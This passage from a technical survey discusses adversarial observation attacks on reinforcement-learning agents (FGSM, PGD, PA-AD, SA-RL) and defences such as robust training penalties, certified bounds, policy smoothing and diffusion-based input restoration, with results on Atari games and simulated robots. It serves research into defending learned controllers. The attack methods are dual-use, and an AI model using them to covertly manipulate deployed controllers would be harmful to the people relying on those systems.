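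They also mapped the agent's choices around a single frame by moving the input along the FGSM direction and a random perpendicular direction, and recording the most common action at each point. The original agent's map was a patchwork of different actions, and retraining seemed to make it more fragmented. The map shows only a two-dimensional slice of a space with thousands of dimensions, but it suggests that perturbations leading to other actions still existed after FGSM had stopped finding them.

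### When the gradient misleads the attacker

A gradient attack can fail because the gradient is uninformative, even though a suitable perturbation exists. In an invented example, the attacker can change one input by *d*, up to 0.05 in either direction. The victim's preferred action leads the target action by

$$m(d) = \begin{cases} 0.08 & d < -0.01 \\ 0.1 + 2d & -0.01 \le d \le 0.01 \\ 0.17 - 5d & d > 0.01 \end{cases}$$

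At *d* = 0 the lead grows as *d* rises, so FGSM lowers *d* to −0.05, where the lead is still 0.08. PGD, also starting at *d* = 0, gets stuck just below −0.01, where the lead no longer changes with *d*. But raising *d* to 0.05 would put the target ahead by 0.08. PGD with a random start finds this solution from the 40% of starting points above 0.01.

Training against FGSM can produce a small misleading slope around the clean input. This is because it trains the network to choose well at the one point FGSM reaches, and such a slope achieves that as well as real stability does.

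Zhang and colleagues give an example of an attack that takes its gradient from the wrong network. They attacked an ordinary PPO agent on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, whose return was 4,620 without an attack. Following the gradient of the agent's own value network reduced the return to 4,589, less damage than random noise did (4,480). They then trained a new Q-network for the same policy, with a penalty that kept its values stable under small changes in the action. An attack using this network's gradient reduced the return to 914. An evaluation with only the first attack would have made an undefended agent look robust.

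### Penalising changes in the policy

Simply adding attacks to training often fails. Zhang and colleagues trained DQNs with perturbations on half the frames. These agents played worse than ordinary DQNs when there was no attack, and no better under PGD. On the simulated robot Hopper, the same approach reduced a PPO agent's return without an attack from 3,168 to 174.

Their own method leaves the training data clean and adds a penalty to the loss. For a DQN, with *a*\* as the preferred action in the clean state *s* and *B*(*s*) as the set of states within the budget, the penalty is

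$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

The part in square brackets is an untargeted attacker's margin loss. Training lowers its worst-case value until *a*\* leads every other action by at least *c*, a small constant. Because any successful targeted attack must stop the agent from choosing *a*\*, the penalty works against all targets at once. For stochastic policies, Zhang and colleagues penalise the KL divergence between the action probabilities in the clean state and those in the worst perturbed state.

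To compute the penalty, the designer has to find the worst perturbation. PGD may miss it, and training then doesn't protect the policy against it. The alternative is a convex relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose worst case is easy to calculate and at least as bad. That worst case is an upper bound on the effect of every perturbation in the budget, so lowering it during training also limits the effect of perturbations that no attack would find.

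The table gives average returns without an attack and under ten steps of untargeted PGD at ε = 1/255.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 to −21.0 | 34.0 to 0.0 | 1,308 to 56 |
| Attacks on half the frames | 10.1 to −21.0 | 25.4 to 0.0 | 1,126 to 9 |
| Penalty, using PGD | 21.0 to 21.0 | 33.9 to 23.7 | 1,245 to 1,006 |
| Penalty, using convex relaxation | 21.0 to 21.0 | 30.0 to 30.0 | 1,235 to 1,232 |

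The relaxed penalty lowered the normal score by about 12% on Freeway and 6% on BankHeist. Raising PGD to 50 steps did no further damage. In some tasks the penalty improved performance even without an attack. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 inputs, it raised a PPO agent's normal return from 5,271 to 6,624, or to 6,401 in its relaxed form.

Some loss of normal performance can be unavoidable. In the three-state example from the section on target policies, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 in every state without an attack and zero with one, while acting at random gives 50 either way. Always taking action 1 gives 100 from two of the states and zero from the third. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that, among policies that consider only the current observation, there may be no single policy that is best in every state under attack.

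### Training against a learned attacker

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the paper that introduced SA-RL, also proposes ATLA, which alternates between training an attacker to lower the return of a fixed agent and training the agent against the fixed attacker. Memory can help the agent because earlier observations contain clues about the true state that the latest, perturbed observation may hide.

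Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL attacker with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. They compared it with a version of ATLA that had memory and used Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The table gives PPO agents' returns without an attack, then their lowest average return under any of five attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 to 160 | 4,472 to 804 | 7,117 to −660 | 5,687 to −2,580 |
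| Penalty only | 3,705 to 856 | 4,487 to 1,042 | 3,632 to 2,512 | 4,292 to −1,296 |
| ATLA | 3,291 to 1,232 | 3,842 to 1,224 | 6,157 to 2,576 | 5,359 to 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 to 1,529 | 4,178 to 2,248 | 6,289 to 3,840 | 5,469 to 2,986 |

PA-ATLA was the most robust method on all four robots and reduced the normal return by less than 12% on each. The penalty alone reduced it by about half on HalfCheetah. On Ant, the agent trained with the penalty still earned a return of 2,511 under SA-RL, the strongest earlier attack, but PA-AD reduced its return to −1,296 with the same budget.

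PA-ATLA may have a similar weakness. Its Hopper agent earned 2,521 against PA-AD, the attack it was trained against, but only 1,529 against SA-RL. A future attacker could push these returns lower. All the attacks in these tests were designed only to reduce reward.

### Keeping the task solvable

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) explain why attacks of fixed strength can ruin training. Their example is an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from a badly distorted observation, but on the bridge the same distortion makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. It then never receives the reward it needs to learn from. Weak attacks avoid this problem, but the agent learns little from them.

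Their method adjusts the attack's strength to the situation. An attack is acceptable only if the best policy for coping with it can still achieve

$$Q_{\text{attack}} \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

If the best achievable return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then α = 0.6 means that a return of at least 68 must remain achievable. A network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the method mostly samples strengths that meet this condition.

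Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah. Agents trained at one attack strength resisted attacks of that strength well but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones, unlike Kos and Song's Pong agent. Training on random strengths gave broader resistance, and training on the adjusted attacks worked better still, with the best results at α = 0.6. The main tests used a one-step gradient attack in both training and evaluation. Other attacks gave similar results, but the experiments covered only one robot.

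### Proving that no perturbation works

A certificate replaces the search for a perturbation with a calculation that covers every perturbation within the budget. If the preferred action's lowest possible Q-value under these perturbations is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, none of them can change the action.

The two-input victim from the section on iterative attacks is a simple test case. "Up" always has a Q-value of 1. With a budget of ε on each input, "stay" can reach at most 0.8 + 5ε and "down" at most 0.6 + 4ε.

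| Budget | Highest "stay" | Highest "down" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.72 | The victim always moves up |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.80 | The action can change, but never to "down" |
| 0.15 | 1.55 | 1.20 | These bounds prove nothing about "down" |
| 0.30 | 2.30 | 1.80 | An attacker can induce "down" |

At a perturbation budget of 0.05, the bounds fail to certify the preferred action but still rule out "down". Ruling out one target requires only that some other action always has a higher value, so a defender worried about one particular action can often certify a larger budget. At 0.15 the bounds are too loose to rule out "down", even though forcing it takes a budget of 0.28. They are loose because they compare the highest value of "down" with the lowest values of the other actions, even when no single perturbation produces both.

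Deep networks make this worse, because the looseness can grow at each layer. Suppose two neurons both equal *d*, and an action's Q-value is 0.5 plus the first neuron minus the second. The Q-value is always 0.5. But if *d* can vary by 0.1 either way and the program tracks each neuron's range separately, it computes a Q-value range of 0.3 to 0.7. A convex relaxation can track such links between neurons, but Zhang and colleagues still could certify none of the actions of ordinary DQNs at ε = 1/255. Training with the relaxed penalty raised the share of certified actions to 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. Training with the PGD penalty left it at zero, even on Pong, where the agent lost no points under attack.

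Korkmaz reports overcoming this defence with Carlini-Wagner perturbations below 1/255 on RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. This is consistent with the certification results for the first two games, where some actions were uncertified. The Freeway result seems to contradict the 100% certification rate, since a valid certificate means that no perturbation that small can change the action. But that rate covers only one trained agent and the frames it visited over 50 episodes, so Korkmaz may have attacked other frames or a separately trained agent, perhaps one trained with the PGD penalty.

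Korkmaz also found that defensive training changes which perturbations an agent is vulnerable to. The smallest successful perturbations against defended agents contained more broad, smooth changes and less fine detail. Korkmaz then set one pixel at a time to zero and measured how much value the agent lost when this changed its action. In Pong, the effect on an ordinary agent was as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over about 2,480 of the 7,056 pixels, compared with about 4 pixels for the defended agent. These figures measure how concentrated the effect is, not its size, but they suggest that training against tiny changes to every pixel may not protect an agent from large changes to a few.

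### From one action to the whole return

A certificate for each action also guarantees the return if it holds at every step, because the attacked agent then takes the same actions as it would without the attack. If it fails even once, the agent may reach uncertified states. Assuming steps are independent, BankHeist's certification rate of 98.4% gives about a 20% chance that 100 consecutive steps are certified.

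CARRL, a 2019 defence by Lütjens and colleagues, works out the lowest Q-value each action could have within the budget and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this guarantees only the network's estimate of the reward at each step, not the reward the agent will collect, a distinction that matters most where the Q-values are wrong.

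Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify actions and returns separately. (This Wu is not the lead author of the 2025 survey.) For actions, they average each Q-value over many copies of the state with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Averages change slowly as the input moves. If *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are the two highest averages, rescaled so that the network's possible values run from 0 to 1, the action cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 length up to

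$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Replacing *q*<sub>2</sub> with the target action's average gives the radius within which the attacker cannot induce that target. With σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40, the preferred action is safe up to 0.006, and the attacker cannot induce the third action with a perturbation shorter than 0.025.

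More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings them closer together, so the best σ depends on the game and the agent. The certificate relies on an estimate of the network's range of Q-values, and it holds only with high probability because the program estimates the averages from a sample. On Pong, Wu and colleagues found that some states were much easier to certify than others, in a pattern that repeated through the game. RADIAL, whose training also uses bounds on the network's outputs, produced the most certifiable agents on Freeway.

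For returns, one of their methods searches through the different courses the game could take under attack and finds the lowest return. Kumar and colleagues instead certify the return directly and let individual actions change. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing its action. The attacker has a total L2 budget *B* for the episode and can save it for critical moments. If the agent reaches a given score with probability *p* without an attack, it still does so under attack with probability at least

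$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\Big)$$

The difficult part of the proof is handling an attacker who can react to what has happened so far, including the effects of earlier noise. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst case, reacting is no better than spending the whole budget on one input number at the first step. With *p* = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, the guaranteed probability is 91% for a budget of 0.2 and 63% for a budget of 0.4.

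On Pong and cart-pole, the guaranteed average return was higher than undefended agents earned under a practical attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained tighter guarantees, with the largest gain on Freeway. It also found that too much noise lowers the reward. In its experiments, the attacker can change each frame only once, when it arrives.

A guaranteed return does not rule out a targeted attack, because the victim can score well while doing what the attacker wants. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as whether the agent ends up where the attacker wants it. If that happens in 1% of episodes without an attack, an attacker can raise the rate to at most about 9% when σ = 0.2 and *B* = 0.2.

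### Certified sizes and attack sizes

The table compares the certified budget with L-infinity budgets from attacks on Atari agents. The attacked agents had no defence.

| Result | Budget on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|
| PA-AD reduces a DQN to the lowest score in Pong | 0.0002 |
| Huang and colleagues' untargeted FGSM often halves the return | 0.001 |
| **Certificate: all of the defended DQN's actions in Pong and Freeway** | **0.0039** |
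| Hussenot and colleagues' iterative attacks make a DQN copy Rainbow | about 0.006, newest frame only |
| Ali and colleagues' targeted PGD reaches 100% success in Pong | 0.031 |
| Hussenot and colleagues' precomputed masks make a DQN copy Rainbow | 0.04, newest frame only |

The certificate covers the first two budgets but not those at which attackers could reliably control single actions. Attackers may need even larger budgets to do this against defended agents, though in Ali and colleagues' tests, targeted PGD with a budget of 0.031 usually succeeded against the RADIAL agents.

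Smoothing certificates use the L2 norm, in which small changes to many pixels add up. Changing every number in an Atari state by 0.001 gives an L2 length of 0.168, far more than the 0.006 and 0.025 in the example above. To reach 0.168 with the same averages, the agent would need noise with σ = 2.6, which would obscure an image whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel of each new 84 by 84 frame by 0.001 also uses up the episode budget of *B* = 0.4 after only 22 frames.

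### Restoring the input

Another kind of defence tries to undo the perturbation before the policy sees it. A diffusion model, trained on clean observations, learns to turn a noisy image into a plausible one in small steps. At run time it takes the perturbed observation, along with the agent's recent history, and reconstructs what the true state probably was. The policy then acts on the reconstruction. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, report that two such defences, DMBP and DP-DQN, withstand norm-bounded attacks such as PGD and PA-AD even at large budgets. (The PA-AD paper has a different lead author named Sun.)

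These results don't certify robustness. An attacker who ignores the diffusion model computes the gradient for the wrong system, and one who includes it must compute gradients through many random steps, so either could miss a perturbation that works.

Sun, Liu and colleagues attribute the success of these defences mainly to a weakness in the attacks. Even when each pixel can change by up to 15/255, a perturbed street scene still has its pedestrians in the same places, so the diffusion model can recognise the scene and remove the noise. The defences do not protect against perturbations that change what the image means. If the altered frame shows a plausible empty crossing, nothing in it indicates that the model should restore a pedestrian. In their tests, such changes reduced the return by more than 50% in various environments, against every defence tested. These attacks, too, aimed only to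 lower the reward.

### What a norm leaves out

Researchers limit the norm of the perturbation so that the attack goes unnoticed, but the norm is only loosely related to how noticeable a change is. In the driving example, noise within 15/255 per pixel visibly spoils the image, while a realistic image of an empty crossing looks normal but is much further from the original in the L-infinity norm. Sun, Liu and colleagues therefore ask whether the altered frame could occur in that environment, whether it follows from the frames before it, and how closely it resembles the true scene. An attack can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a false scene that follows naturally from earlier false ones would fool an observer who sees only the altered video, but not one who can also see the road.

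These properties are harder to calculate than a norm. Sun, Liu and colleagues estimate them with an anomaly detector and image-similarity scores, so their results depend on how accurate those estimates are. Certificates use a norm because it defines a precise set of perturbations.

People may also notice an attack for reasons unrelated to the image, as in Jin and colleagues' surgical test, where slowed video revealed the PGD attack. When nobody watches the input, as with many automated controllers, the relevant limit is what an automatic check would detect.

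A norm makes more sense for measurement error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from an inaccurate GPS position. If the receiver is accurate to within a few metres, a certificate for that range covers every error it can make. An attacker who can replace the reading with any other plausible position is not limited to that range.
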